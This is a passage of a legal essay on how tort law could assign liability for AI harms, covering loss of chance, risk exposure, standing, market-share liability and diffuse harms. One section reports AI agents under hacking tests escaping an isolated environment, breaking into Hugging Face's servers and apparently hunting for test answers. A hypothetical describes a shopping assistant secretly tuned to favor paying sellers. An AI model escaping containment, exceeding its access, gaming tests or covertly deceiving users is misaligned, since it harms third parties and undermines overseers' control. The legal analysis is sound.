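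One objection to partial damages is that they are wrong in every case. Of the 50 families in the first example, 20 should get $1 million and 30 should get nothing, yet all of them get $400,000. The ordinary rule would pay none of them, so it is wrong only about the 20. Simons replies that when nobody can identify those 20 families, the number of mistakes matters less than whether the negligent party pays for roughly the harm it caused. That is persuasive for deterrence, but partial damages are still a compromise as compensation, because the families who were actually wronged recover only 40% of their loss.

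Simons nevertheless opposes extending partial damages to every case of uncertain causation, which he calls "a cure worse than the disease". If a supermarket over-waxes its floor and a running teenager falls, the court will have no study of how much the extra wax raised the risk, and both sides would pay experts to argue over an unknown number. Pressman answers that judges can check the evidence case by case, using the rule against speculative damages they already apply to lost profits. If the figures are too speculative, the court would return to the ordinary rule. A family with a 40% case would therefore need good statistics to recover anything, and a developer facing a 57% case would need them to get a reduction. Pressman also expects more settlements, because the range of possible outcomes would be narrower than everything or nothing.

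The *Matsuyama* court gave several reasons for keeping the doctrine within medicine. One was that medicine has better statistics. Pressman fairly replies that courts should therefore examine the statistics in each case, not exclude whole fields. The court also said that doctors, unlike most people, undertake to give their patients the best possible chance. Pressman answers that every duty of care exists to improve somebody's odds. That answer is less convincing if the lost chance is the injury. A patient goes to a doctor for a better chance of recovery, much as Chaplin had a contract for a chance of winning, but few people use a chatbot to improve their odds. Under the theory Pressman prefers, however, the injury is the death, so it doesn't matter whether anyone promised the victim better odds.

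For now, the more cautious view prevails. A 2010 Restatement volume warned that the loss-of-chance doctrine was "of potentially enormous scope" and left any extension beyond medicine to future development. The 2024 draft on medical malpractice repeats the warning. A family suing a chatbot developer today would therefore be asking for an extension that even states with the doctrine have rarely allowed.

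### When the only evidence is a death rate

The chatbot example assumed that everyone knew the true death rates, but chance can greatly affect counts this small. If researchers compared 100,000 users with 100,000 similar people and counted 50 deaths against 30, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users' deaths caused by the chatbot would run from about 6% to 62%, which includes values on both sides of the doubling threshold. If each group had a million people and the rates were the same, the interval would narrow to between 31% and 48%. Proportional liability is therefore more practical for a product with a huge number of users than for one that harms a few people in a small market.

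More data would not help if the two groups were different to begin with. People who spend their evenings talking to a chatbot may already be lonelier than people who don't. If equally lonely people without the chatbot would have suffered 40 deaths rather than 30, the chatbot's share of the 50 deaths falls from 40% to 20%. A developer could get a more reliable comparison by giving a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users and tracking both halves. But it may decide not to run that test because the families' lawyers could ask for the results.

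The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the negligence, which is harder than isolating the effect of the product. Suppose that 50 users die, that 45 would have died if the developer had taken reasonable care, and that 30 would have died without the chatbot. The chatbot caused 20 deaths but the negligence caused only five, so the ratio method would award each family 10% of its loss, not 40%. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all 20 deaths. According to Pressman, Shavell has recently proposed a similar result for negligence, in which a careless injurer would pay for all the harm its conduct caused, including harm it would have caused even with reasonable care.

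A more basic objection is that an average may be a poor guide to any one person. Gentry, in *Damned Causation*, divides victims into the "avoidable", who would have been unharmed without the negligence, and the "inevitable", who would have been harmed anyway. The avoidable share is the number the ratio method uses. Gentry argues that courts should first adjust it to people like the plaintiff, using factors such as age and medical history, and then consider any evidence the injury left behind. She particularly objects to letting a threshold keep a case from the jury. One study found that driving 1% faster raises the chance of a crash by about 2%. If courts required a doubling of risk, a plaintiff could not blame speeding for a crash in a 70-mph zone unless the driver had been going at least 105 mph.

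Simons reports that Gentry would accept proportional damages only where nothing distinguishes the plaintiff's injury from the others. Many chatbot deaths would not meet that test, because the conversations leave a record. If the transcripts showed that the chatbot encouraged 15 of the 50 users to kill themselves and only helped the other 35 with homework, paying every family 40% of full damages would give the families of the 15 much too little and the other families much too much. A jury that read the transcripts could award full damages to most or all of the 15 families and nothing to the rest, and the total would still be close to the harm the developer caused.

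Other AI systems could do harm that leaves no such trace. If an AI system runs a power plant's filters badly and lets out more soot, heart attacks in the surrounding towns might rise from 300 a year to 360. Nothing in any patient's body would show whether soot caused the heart attack, so under the ordinary rule the developer would pay for none of the 60 extra heart attacks, even with excellent statistical evidence. The ratio method would give each of the 360 patients a sixth of their loss, if enough of them noticed the pattern and sued.

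## Can someone recover for a risk that has not yet caused injury?

In the loss-of-chance cases, the patient had already died or suffered serious harm, and the dispute was about the cause. Suppose instead that an AI system runs a chemical plant badly and a toxic substance gets into a town's water. Everyone feels well, but some people will probably fall ill in 20 years. They usually can't recover damages until they do, because a negligence claim requires damage and a higher risk is not damage. Courts make exceptions for some kinds of fear, for the cost of medical tests and for money that people sensibly spend to protect themselves.

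### Fear of a disease that may never come

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter at Grand Central Terminal in New York, spent about an hour a day for three years stripping asbestos insulation from pipes, which covered him in dust. His experts estimated that the exposure had added between 1% and 5% to his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease, but he had no symptoms. He sued the railroad for his fear and for the cost of extra medical checkups.

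In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a railroad worker's claims for emotional distress and the cost of medical checkups. The federal law on injured railroad workers allows recovery for emotional distress after a physical impact, but the Court held that contact with a substance that might cause disease years later does not count as such an impact. It also refused him a lump sum for checkups, noting that tens of millions of people may have had exposures that would justify some extra testing.

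Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the Court held by five votes to four that a worker with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, can recover for a genuine and serious fear of cancer as part of the suffering that the disease causes. The six workers in the case had asbestosis, and an expert testified that about 10% of people with it die of mesothelioma, a cancer. The trial judge had told the jury to award nothing for the increased risk itself. A worker with clear lungs still cannot recover for fear of cancer, however frightened he is, even though one with mild scarring can.

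California's rule depends more on the size of the risk. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), a tire factory had sent toxic waste to a landfill that wasn't meant to take it, and chemicals reached the wells of four neighbors. The trial court awarded them $800,000 for their fear of cancer. The California Supreme Court held that people without a physical injury can recover for such fear only if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows they are more likely than not to get cancer. It relaxed that requirement for defendants who act with malice or in conscious disregard of others' safety.

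People who fear an AI catastrophe would recover little under either approach. In the earlier example of the stolen AI model, millions of people might reasonably worry about a pathogen, but none has a bodily injury or is more likely than not to die of it.

### Tests and other precautions

Claims for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch a disease early, have done better than claims for fear. A federal appeals court gave the standard argument for them in 1984, in a case about orphans who had survived a plane crash and might have had brain damage. The court imagined a careless motorcyclist knocking a man down. The man lands on his head, his doctor recommends tests, and they find nothing wrong. It seems fair that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests, since the man would not have needed them without the accident.

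The *Potter* court accepted this reasoning and held that the neighbors could recover the cost of monitoring without showing that they would probably get cancer, as long as the tests were a reasonable response. Whether the tests were reasonable depended on how heavy the exposure was, how toxic the chemicals were, how much the risk had risen, how serious the disease would be and whether finding it early would help. The trial court had put the cost at $142,975.

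Massachusetts allowed a similar claim in *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009). The plaintiffs were Marlboro smokers aged 50 or over who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years. None had a diagnosis of lung cancer, and they wanted the company to pay for chest scans. The court required evidence of a change in the body, but a change below the level of the cell was enough if it substantially raised the risk of a serious disease. A jury later found for Philip Morris. In 2013, New York's highest court rejected an almost identical claim.

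States are divided on whether to allow medical monitoring claims without a present injury. Roughly 15 allow them, more than 20 refuse them, and the rest have not settled the question, though counts differ because some of the decisions are unclear. Vermont's legislature created such a claim in 2022, and New Hampshire's supreme court refused to in 2023. A draft of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement would also allow recovery where wrongful conduct has significantly raised the risk of serious illness and testing would be useful.

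An AI developer's liability could depend more on which state's law applies than on how dangerous its system is. If the chemical plant's AI system exposed 100,000 people who each needed a $300 test every year, the bill would be $30 million a year in a state that allows the claim and nothing in one that doesn't, at least until people fell ill. The bill also depends on the price of the test rather than the size of the risk. If someone stole a dangerous AI model, doctors would have nothing to test for, so its developer would owe nothing under this doctrine.

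The same reasoning covers precautions outside medicine. The Second Restatement allows people endangered by a wrongdoer to recover what they reasonably spend to avert the harm. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Bros.* (2011), hackers had stolen up to 4.2 million card numbers from a grocery chain, which knew of about 1,800 cases of fraud. A federal appeals court held that customers could claim the cost of replacing their cards and of identity-theft insurance, even if nobody had yet used their card fraudulently.

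### Is risk itself a harm?

These exceptions all compensate people for something other than the risk itself, such as emotional distress or a medical bill. Philosophers disagree about whether the law could compensate people for the risk directly. Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argued that people have an interest in not being in danger, so someone whose chance of cancer rises is worse off even if they never get it. Stephen Perry had argued the opposite in 1995, on the grounds that a figure such as 2% often reflects only our ignorance of who will fall ill. On this view, a worker who will never get cancer has lost only peace of mind, and a worker who will get it is harmed only by the cancer.

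John Oberdiek has compared imposing a risk to laying a trap in a field. A walker who misses the trap has still lost the option of crossing safely. The comparison explains well why it is wrong to endanger people who escape unhurt, but it is little help in deciding what they should receive. One could base the award on the value of a statistical life, but those who agree with Perry can answer that people pay for safety to avoid the disease, not the risk.

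Even if risk is a harm, compensating people for it creates practical problems. Suppose an AI developer's carelessness gives each of 1,000 people a 2% chance of a disease that a court would value at $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million, and about 20 people will fall ill.

| When the developer pays | Each person who stays well gets | Each person who falls ill gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
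| On illness | $0 | $1 million | $20 million |
| On exposure | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Both times | $20,000 | $1.02 million | $40 million |

Paying everyone who is exposed deters the developer as much as paying only those who fall ill, but the sick then receive only 2% of what they need. Exposed people could in principle use the money to buy insurance against the illness, if such insurance were available. Paying at both exposure and illness charges the developer twice for the same harm. A court could deduct the first payment from the second, but the total would fall only to $39.6 million, because the 980 people who stay well keep their money.

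Early payment also increases the number of claims. At $10,000 per claim, handling 1,000 claims costs $10 million, while handling 20 costs $200,000. Early payment can also use up money that the sick will need. If the developer has only $10 million, paying all 1,000 people now gives each $10,000, while waiting would give each of the 20 who get sick $500,000. Justice Anthony Kennedy raised this objection in his dissent in *Ayers*, because asbestos claims had already bankrupted many companies and workers with cancer might find no money left.

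Waiting is also risky, because the company may no longer exist in 20 years, in which case the sick get nothing. A court-supervised fund that pays for tests as people have them avoids the worst of both problems. It spends money only on people who get tested, and they can still sue later if they fall ill. The *Buckley* Court left open whether it would accept such a fund.

### The right to be in federal court

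The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, so a plaintiff in federal court needs standing as well as a valid tort claim. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Even the federal government must meet this test, and Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) describes a case in which it failed all three parts, partly because its theory relied on several layers of prediction.

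*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) set a strict standard for suing over injuries that have not happened yet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would intercept their calls and emails to people abroad. Some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", though it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk. It added that people can't create standing to sue by spending money to guard against a hypothetical danger. This is hard to reconcile with the tort rule on reasonable precautions, and the outcome depends largely on how real the court thinks the danger is.

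In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court applied this thinking to damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put alerts on people's files because their names matched names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert on his file. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that they could sue over the inaccuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because no business had seen their alerts during the period the case covered. The Court compared their alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer.

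After an appeals court reduced the jury's award, each class member was due about $4,921, which comes to about $40 million for the whole class and about $9 million for the 1,853 people. The Court said that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, if the harm is imminent and substantial. For damages, the risk has to materialize or cause some separate harm, such as distress. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had given each person a right to an accurate file and that violating that right should be enough.

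Claims about AI have already failed for lack of standing. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that a federal court dismissed two news organizations' copyright-law claims for both damages and an injunction on this ground. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii also dismissed a safety suit for lack of standing. Tamlyn Hunt, who represented himself, wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a summary of the ruling, reports that Hunt argued his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The court disagreed but let him rewrite most of his claims. If an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, any one person will have difficulty showing an injury of their own before the catastrophe happens.

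State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing. This is one reason the main lawsuits over the most serious AI incident so far are in a California state court.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, who heads the evaluation group METR, told the hearing that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI said the agents were looking for answers to the test.

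Hugging Face has a fairly ordinary claim for the cost of having its staff investigate the break-in, secure the servers and replace stolen passwords. These losses are purely financial, which makes a negligence claim difficult, but California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer system sue for them, including the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. Customers who replaced their own passwords might recover that expense as a reasonable precaution. OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, because a state law in force since January 2026 bars that defense.

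The incident also showed that agents might get out again and do much more damage. In its complaint against OpenAI, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), California warns that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million and OpenAI's testing methods carry a 1% chance of a future escape that does $1 billion of damage to hospitals. The expected harm from that escape is $10 million, five times what Hugging Face lost, but no hospital can collect any of it today. Compensatory damages would therefore reflect only the $2 million, although a court might add punitive damages. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley summed up the principle he favored as "if you break it, you pay for it," which also covers only damage that has already happened.

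Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

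The agents did not break into LASST's computers, so it can't claim damages under the computer crime law. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. They can also ask for the return of money the defendant took from them, but not for damages. LASST had paid OpenAI nothing, so it has no money to get back. An injunction also suits its purpose better. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), Whitmer says he hopes an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

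LASST still has to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. That probably wouldn't be enough in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization can't establish standing just by spending its own resources in response to a defendant's conduct. But California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue an insurer under the Unfair Competition Law after its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that an AI safety group would tell people about AI accidents anyway.

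A court can issue an injunction without putting a dollar figure on the danger, but it has to decide what to order. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization. If OpenAI's agents escaped again without its knowledge, the company might not have violated that part of the order. LASST's complaint alleges actual knowledge or willful blindness, and also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. A broad ban covers more accidents but gives engineers less guidance on what they must change. An order listing required safeguards would be clearer, but the judge would then have to decide how to test AI agents safely, a kind of decision that liability was supposed to leave to the companies.

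OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and news reports up to mid-November 2026 mention no ruling. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit in the same court. Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A state official can bring such a case without having suffered a loss. OpenAI replied that Bonta's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

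The state also wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation, and it doesn't measure the danger to anyone else. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and counting those incidents would give about $200,000. Counting each of the 700 agents would give $1.75 million, and counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions they took against Hugging Face would give $44 million.

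## Who pays when nobody can tell whose product caused the harm?

Nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but other victims of AI will know much less about whose product harmed them. In the earlier hospital example, a criminal used AI-written code to shut down the hospital's network. Several models could have written the code, but none was more likely than not to be the source, so the ordinary rule on causation protected every developer. American courts have let some plaintiffs sue without identifying the maker, mostly over a single drug, and British courts have done something similar in asbestos cases.

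### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

The American rule, called alternative liability, began with the California Supreme Court's decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired at a quail that had flown up between them and their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit Summers in the eye. Both men were using the same gauge of shotgun and the same size of shot, so each was 50% likely to have fired the pellet, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The court reasoned that if each could escape liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing. It therefore required each man to prove that he hadn't fired the pellet. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss, and they could settle between themselves how to split it.

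Judith Sindell had a similar problem with far more possible defendants. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic estrogen that drug companies sold to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration ordered the companies to stop, because DES could cause cancer in daughters exposed before birth. The cancer took at least ten years to appear. All DES had the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had. By the time Sindell had a tumor removed, nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

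In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Justice Mosk explained that the hunters' rule didn't fit because about 200 companies had made DES and only five were involved in the appeal, so quite possibly none of the five had made the pills. The companies also hadn't acted together in the legal sense, because relying on each other's tests didn't amount to an agreement to be careless.

The court adopted market-share liability by four votes to three, looking at how much DES the sued companies had sold rather than how many of its makers were sued. If the defendants had together sold a "substantial share" of the DES a plaintiff's mother might have taken, each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. Sindell's lawyers said that Eli Lilly and five or six others had made 90% of all DES. One company had already left her case by showing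 that it began making DES only after she was born.

If a court values a daughter's injuries at $1 million, a company with 40% of the market pays $400,000. If the companies she sues sold only 90% of the drug between them, their payments fall $100,000 short. Mosk returned to this shortfall in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) and held that the plaintiff bears it. Otherwise, a company with a tiny share might have to pay for all the companies that had closed or that California's courts couldn't reach.

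The argument for the rule is that its errors even out across cases. A company that sold 40% of the DES caused about 40% of the injuries, so if it pays 40% of every award, it pays for roughly the harm it did. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could owe money to a woman it had probably never harmed. He also thought DES daughters would do better than ordinary victims, who recover nothing if the person who injured them is bankrupt. *Brown* reduced that advantage, since a DES daughter now cannot recover a bankrupt maker's share.

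### Which market, and whose risk?

California's courts spent years trying to determine market shares for smaller areas before they settled on national figures. New York had nearly 500 DES suits pending when its highest court decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), and Chief Judge Wachtler's opinion used the national market from the start. A company's national share could be quite different from its share in New York, so the court couldn't claim that each company would pay for the injuries it had caused there. Wachtler instead based liability on the risk each company had created for the public at large.

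Because of that change, a company that sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay its share in New York even if it can prove that another company made the pills in question. Wachtler thought a company that escaped liability because its pills had a memorable shape would merely be getting a windfall. Judge Mollen disagreed on this point and noted that no other state had gone so far.

Two other states divide damages differently. Washington presumes that all the remaining defendants have equal market shares and lets each prove that its real share was smaller. Those that can't prove their shares make up the difference. Wisconsin lets the jury weigh facts such as each company's market share, testing, warnings and efforts to reduce the danger.

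### How far courts have gone beyond DES

Market-share liability never became general American law, even for DES. The Federalist Society (2005) counts only a handful of state courts that relaxed the rule requiring plaintiffs to identify the maker in the 1980s, and courts in Missouri and Iowa refused to do so. Courts have accepted the doctrine even less often outside DES cases, though Hawaii's supreme court allowed a market-share claim in 1991 by a man with hemophilia who had caught HIV from a blood-clotting product.

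Wisconsin's Supreme Court extended this approach furthest in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), a case about lead paint. Steven Thomas had lead poisoning from paint in old rented houses, but he couldn't tell which company had made the white lead pigment in it. The companies argued that their pigments, unlike DES, had three different chemical formulas and so weren't "fungible", or interchangeable. Drawing on an analysis by the law professor Allen Rostron, the court considered three meanings of that word. Products can do the same job, be impossible to tell apart, or be equally dangerous. The court found that white lead met all three tests, because lead was the ingredient that mattered in every formula.

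Wisconsin's legislature largely abolished the rule in 2011. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin's "Risk-Contribution" Theory* (2021) reports that plaintiffs had filed about 170 suits by then. Three plaintiffs won $6 million in 2019, but an appeals court threw out the judgment two years later. In March 2022 the trial judge ordered judgment for every defendant, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin in *Burton v. American Cyanamid Co.* The statute's exception would not cover injuries from any AI model, because it applies only to people who have no other remedy and were injured by chemically and physically identical products sold in generic packaging.

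A case about guns is closer to AI, because it also involved criminals misusing a product. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), Steven Fox had been shot with a gun that was never found, and a jury had ordered three gun makers to pay part of his damages. Fox argued that the makers' careless marketing had fed the illegal market. New York's highest court rejected his claim. It held that the makers owed him no duty, and that liability shouldn't be divided by market share anyway, because guns differ and each maker's marketing had contributed to the illegal market to a different extent.

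British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed asbestos dust at several workplaces, and nobody could prove scientifically which employer's dust was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed victims to recover damages from any employer that had carelessly and materially increased their risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, so victims had to bear the shares of employers that had gone out of business. Within three months, Parliament reversed that decision for mesothelioma through the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a victim recover full damages from one responsible employer. That employer can then seek contributions from the others.

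The Act covers only mesothelioma, so *Barker* still governs other diseases to which the *Fairchild* exception applies. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the family of a man who died of lung cancer sued six former employers, which together accounted for 35.2% of his exposure to asbestos. The family received £61,600, which was 35.2% of the full damages of £175,000.

British judges have treated *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. It also differs from the DES cases because each employer had exposed the victim to asbestos, whereas most DES makers had probably never put a given daughter in danger. A developer whose model the attacker didn't use is more like those DES makers.

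### An attack with an unidentified model

In a version of the earlier example, a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine and uses the code it writes to shut down a hospital network, at a cost of $100 million. Only three developers' models could have written the code, and they account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the use of such models. If all three developers were negligent and a court applied California's rule, they would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

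Those shares match the harm only if the three models are equally likely to help a criminal. If the largest developer's safeguards make misuse ten times rarer, its contribution to the danger falls from 50 parts to 5, while the others stay at 30 and 20. Dividing each by the new total of 55 gives shares of about 9%, 55% and 36%.

| Developer | Share of use | Pays by market share | Share of risk | Pays by risk |
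|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | $50 million | 9% | $9 million |
| Second | 30% | $30 million | 55% | $55 million |
| Smallest | 20% | $20 million | 36% | $36 million |

Market-share liability also weakens the incentive to build such safeguards. Imagine 100 smaller attacks a year, each causing $1 million of harm, of which the largest developer's model would cause 50. Safeguards on that model would prevent 45 of them. The developer's bill would then fall from $50 million to $27.5 million, its half share of the remaining $55 million. It would save only $22.5 million by preventing $45 million of harm, and the other defendants would save the rest. If the safeguards cost $30 million, it won't install them. The smallest developer has even less incentive, because the same safeguards on its model would prevent $18 million of harm but save it only $3.6 million.

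DES makers had less of this problem. They all sold the same drug, so a maker could reduce the harm it did mainly by selling less, which also reduced its share.

A developer with good safeguards might not be negligent. Under market-share liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove whose product caused the harm, but must still prove that each defendant did something wrong. If the largest developer took reasonable care, it owes nothing, and the hospital recovers only $50 million from the other two, compared with $91 million if shares were based on risk.

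### Does AI suit the doctrine?

Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI well. A few very large companies dominate the industry, so a plaintiff could easily sue companies that make up a substantial share of the market. Their models work in similar ways, and some harm, such as harm from AI-assisted gene editing, might appear only years later, as it did with DES. She also cites a moral argument from earlier proposals on self-driving cars and online harms that companies which learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards all bear some responsibility for a flawed one.

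The point about concentration is sound, and a concentrated market would have made the DES cases much easier for the courts. The moral argument is weaker, because California and New York both refused to hold DES makers responsible for each other merely for behaving alike. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply market-share liability beyond DES, and that they look for identical products and long-delayed injuries. But a cyberattack does its damage at once, and the attacker's secrecy, rather than the passage of time, hides its source.

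Rostron's three meanings help show where the analogy fails. Two models may write equally effective attack code, and an investigator may be unable to tell their output apart, which is why the hospital can't identify the developer. But the models may not be equally dangerous, and equal danger is the justification for dividing damages by market share. *Hamilton* rejected market-share liability for guns for much the same reason.

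Other people also change how dangerous a model is. Pharmacists handed over DES unchanged, but one person may retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and another may build it into a hacking tool before a criminal chooses a target. The pigment makers in *Thomas* similarly blamed the landlords who let the paint peel, and the court answered that landlords hadn't made the pigment poisonous. A developer could fairly reply that the person who removed the model's safeguards did make it more dangerous.

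Market shares are also hard to measure. Many open-weight models are free, so there are no sales to count. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one person may download a model and never run it while another copies it to a thousand machines. Mosk counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages, and by the same logic a court should count only models that could have written the attack code. If the largest developer's model were too weak to do so, the other two would have 60% and 40% of the relevant market. The court would also have to decide whether a retrained copy counts toward the original developer's share. If the second developer is abroad and never pays, the hospital would be left $30 million short under *Brown*.

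Richardson's objection is much harder to answer when the harm comes from a single enormous attack. The DES makers faced thousands of similar injuries, so overpayments and underpayments could even out. If there is only ever one $100 million attack, two of the three developers pay for something they had no part in, and no other cases offset those payments. This doesn't weaken deterrence, though, because before the attack each developer expected to pay in proportion to its share.

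### When the riskier release leaves less evidence

Unlike the DES makers, who never chose to make their pills untraceable, AI developers can choose how traceable their products are. Ramakrishnan argues that the rules on causation reward the riskier choice of releasing the weights, because a company that does so gives up the server logs that could help trace harm to its model.

Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $10 million of harm a year if it keeps the model on its servers. Victims can trace 80% of this harm to the company, so it expects to pay $8 million. If it releases the weights, the harm rises to $30 million, but victims can trace only 10%, so it expects to pay $3 million. Releasing the weights therefore cuts what the developer expects to pay by more than half, even though it triples the harm. Victims would have to trace about 27% of the harm before release cost the developer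 as much as keeping the model on its servers.

Strict liability would not remove this incentive, since victims must prove causation under that rule too. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence does somewhat better, because a jury might decide that releasing the weights without a good reason was itself careless. The victim would still have to prove causation, but Ramakrishnan says judges often accept weaker proof of it when the carelessness is obvious, as they did in many asbestos cases. This would help a hospital show that a model made a difference to the attack, but it would help less in deciding which of three equally careless developers was responsible.

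One California case could support a stronger rule. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The court made the hotel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Mosk refused to apply *Haft* to DES because the passage of time, not the companies' conduct, had destroyed the evidence. A developer that releases weights is more like the hotel than the DES companies, because the release makes its model harder to trace. But the law required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or put up a warning sign, so the comparison would hold only if the developer had a duty to keep its model traceable.

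A duty to keep provenance records would be hard to meet for released weights. A developer can train a model to leave a statistical watermark in its output, but whoever runs the model can remove it by retraining the model or rewriting the text. Download records show who obtained the model but not what they did with it. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers could keep logs, but a criminal with enough hardware can run the model without them. Provenance records would therefore work best for models that are already the easiest to trace.

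If the hospital sued the developers of both hosted and released models, California's rule would let a hosted developer leave the case by using its logs to prove that its model wasn't the source. The developers of released models usually couldn't prove this, so they would remain and pay their shares. Under New York's rule, a company can't escape liability by proving that it didn't cause the particular injury, so keeping logs wouldn't bring this benefit. Lior expects market-share liability to encourage companies to track their products, but that depends on which version a court adopts.

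Whether a company benefits from records that trace harm to a particular model also depends on how safe the company is. In the table, the largest developer creates 9% of the risk but pays 50% of the bill, so it would gain from any record showing which model an attacker had used. The second developer creates 55% of the risk but pays 30%, so it would prefer that the model not be identified. Charging each company according to the risk it created would remove the second developer's advantage. Wisconsin's list of factors is a precedent, since it includes a company's tests and its efforts to reduce the danger.

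A court would still need a defensible number for each model's risk. The example assumed a tenfold difference, but the actual difference would depend on the type of attack, the version of the model and how easily users can remove its safeguards. Wachtler rejected Wisconsin's method because juries would have had to repeat that kind of inquiry in hundreds of cases. An independent body could test each model once and publish a figure for every court to use, much as California compiled one set of national market shares for DES. Washington's approach would help with developers that refuse to cooperate. If the court presumed that an untested model was as dangerous as the worst one on the market, its developer would have a reason to submit it for testing.

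Making developers pay more for open release may also lead them to hold back models worth releasing. Ramakrishnan raised this objection against strict liability, and it is strongest for free models.

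## What can the law do about harm spread thinly across many people?

The hospital in the last example had $100 million to gain by suing but could not identify which developer to sue. Suppose instead that a developer promises users of its AI shopping assistant the best price but secretly tunes it to favor sellers that pay commission, and its 200 million users each overpay by $5. Hardly any of them would sue over $5, even though the harm totals $1 billion and it is clear who caused it.

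American law has several ways to address harm spread thinly across many people. Victims can sue together in a class action. A legislature can set a sum for each violation, payable either to victims (statutory damages) or to the government (a civil penalty). A state can also sue to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public. How much a defendant must pay for the same harm depends heavily on which of these the law provides.

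| Tool | What sets the amount | Bill for the shopping assistant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | The members' losses | $1 billion | Losses that members can't prove |
| Statutory damages | A fixed sum per violation | $20 billion at $100 per user | The size of the loss |
| Civil penalty | A sum per violation, up to a maximum | Up to $1 trillion at $5,000 per user | The size of the loss, and payment to victims |
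| Public nuisance | The cost of ending the harm | Probably nothing, since overcharging shoppers invades no public right | Harm already suffered |

### Suing as a class

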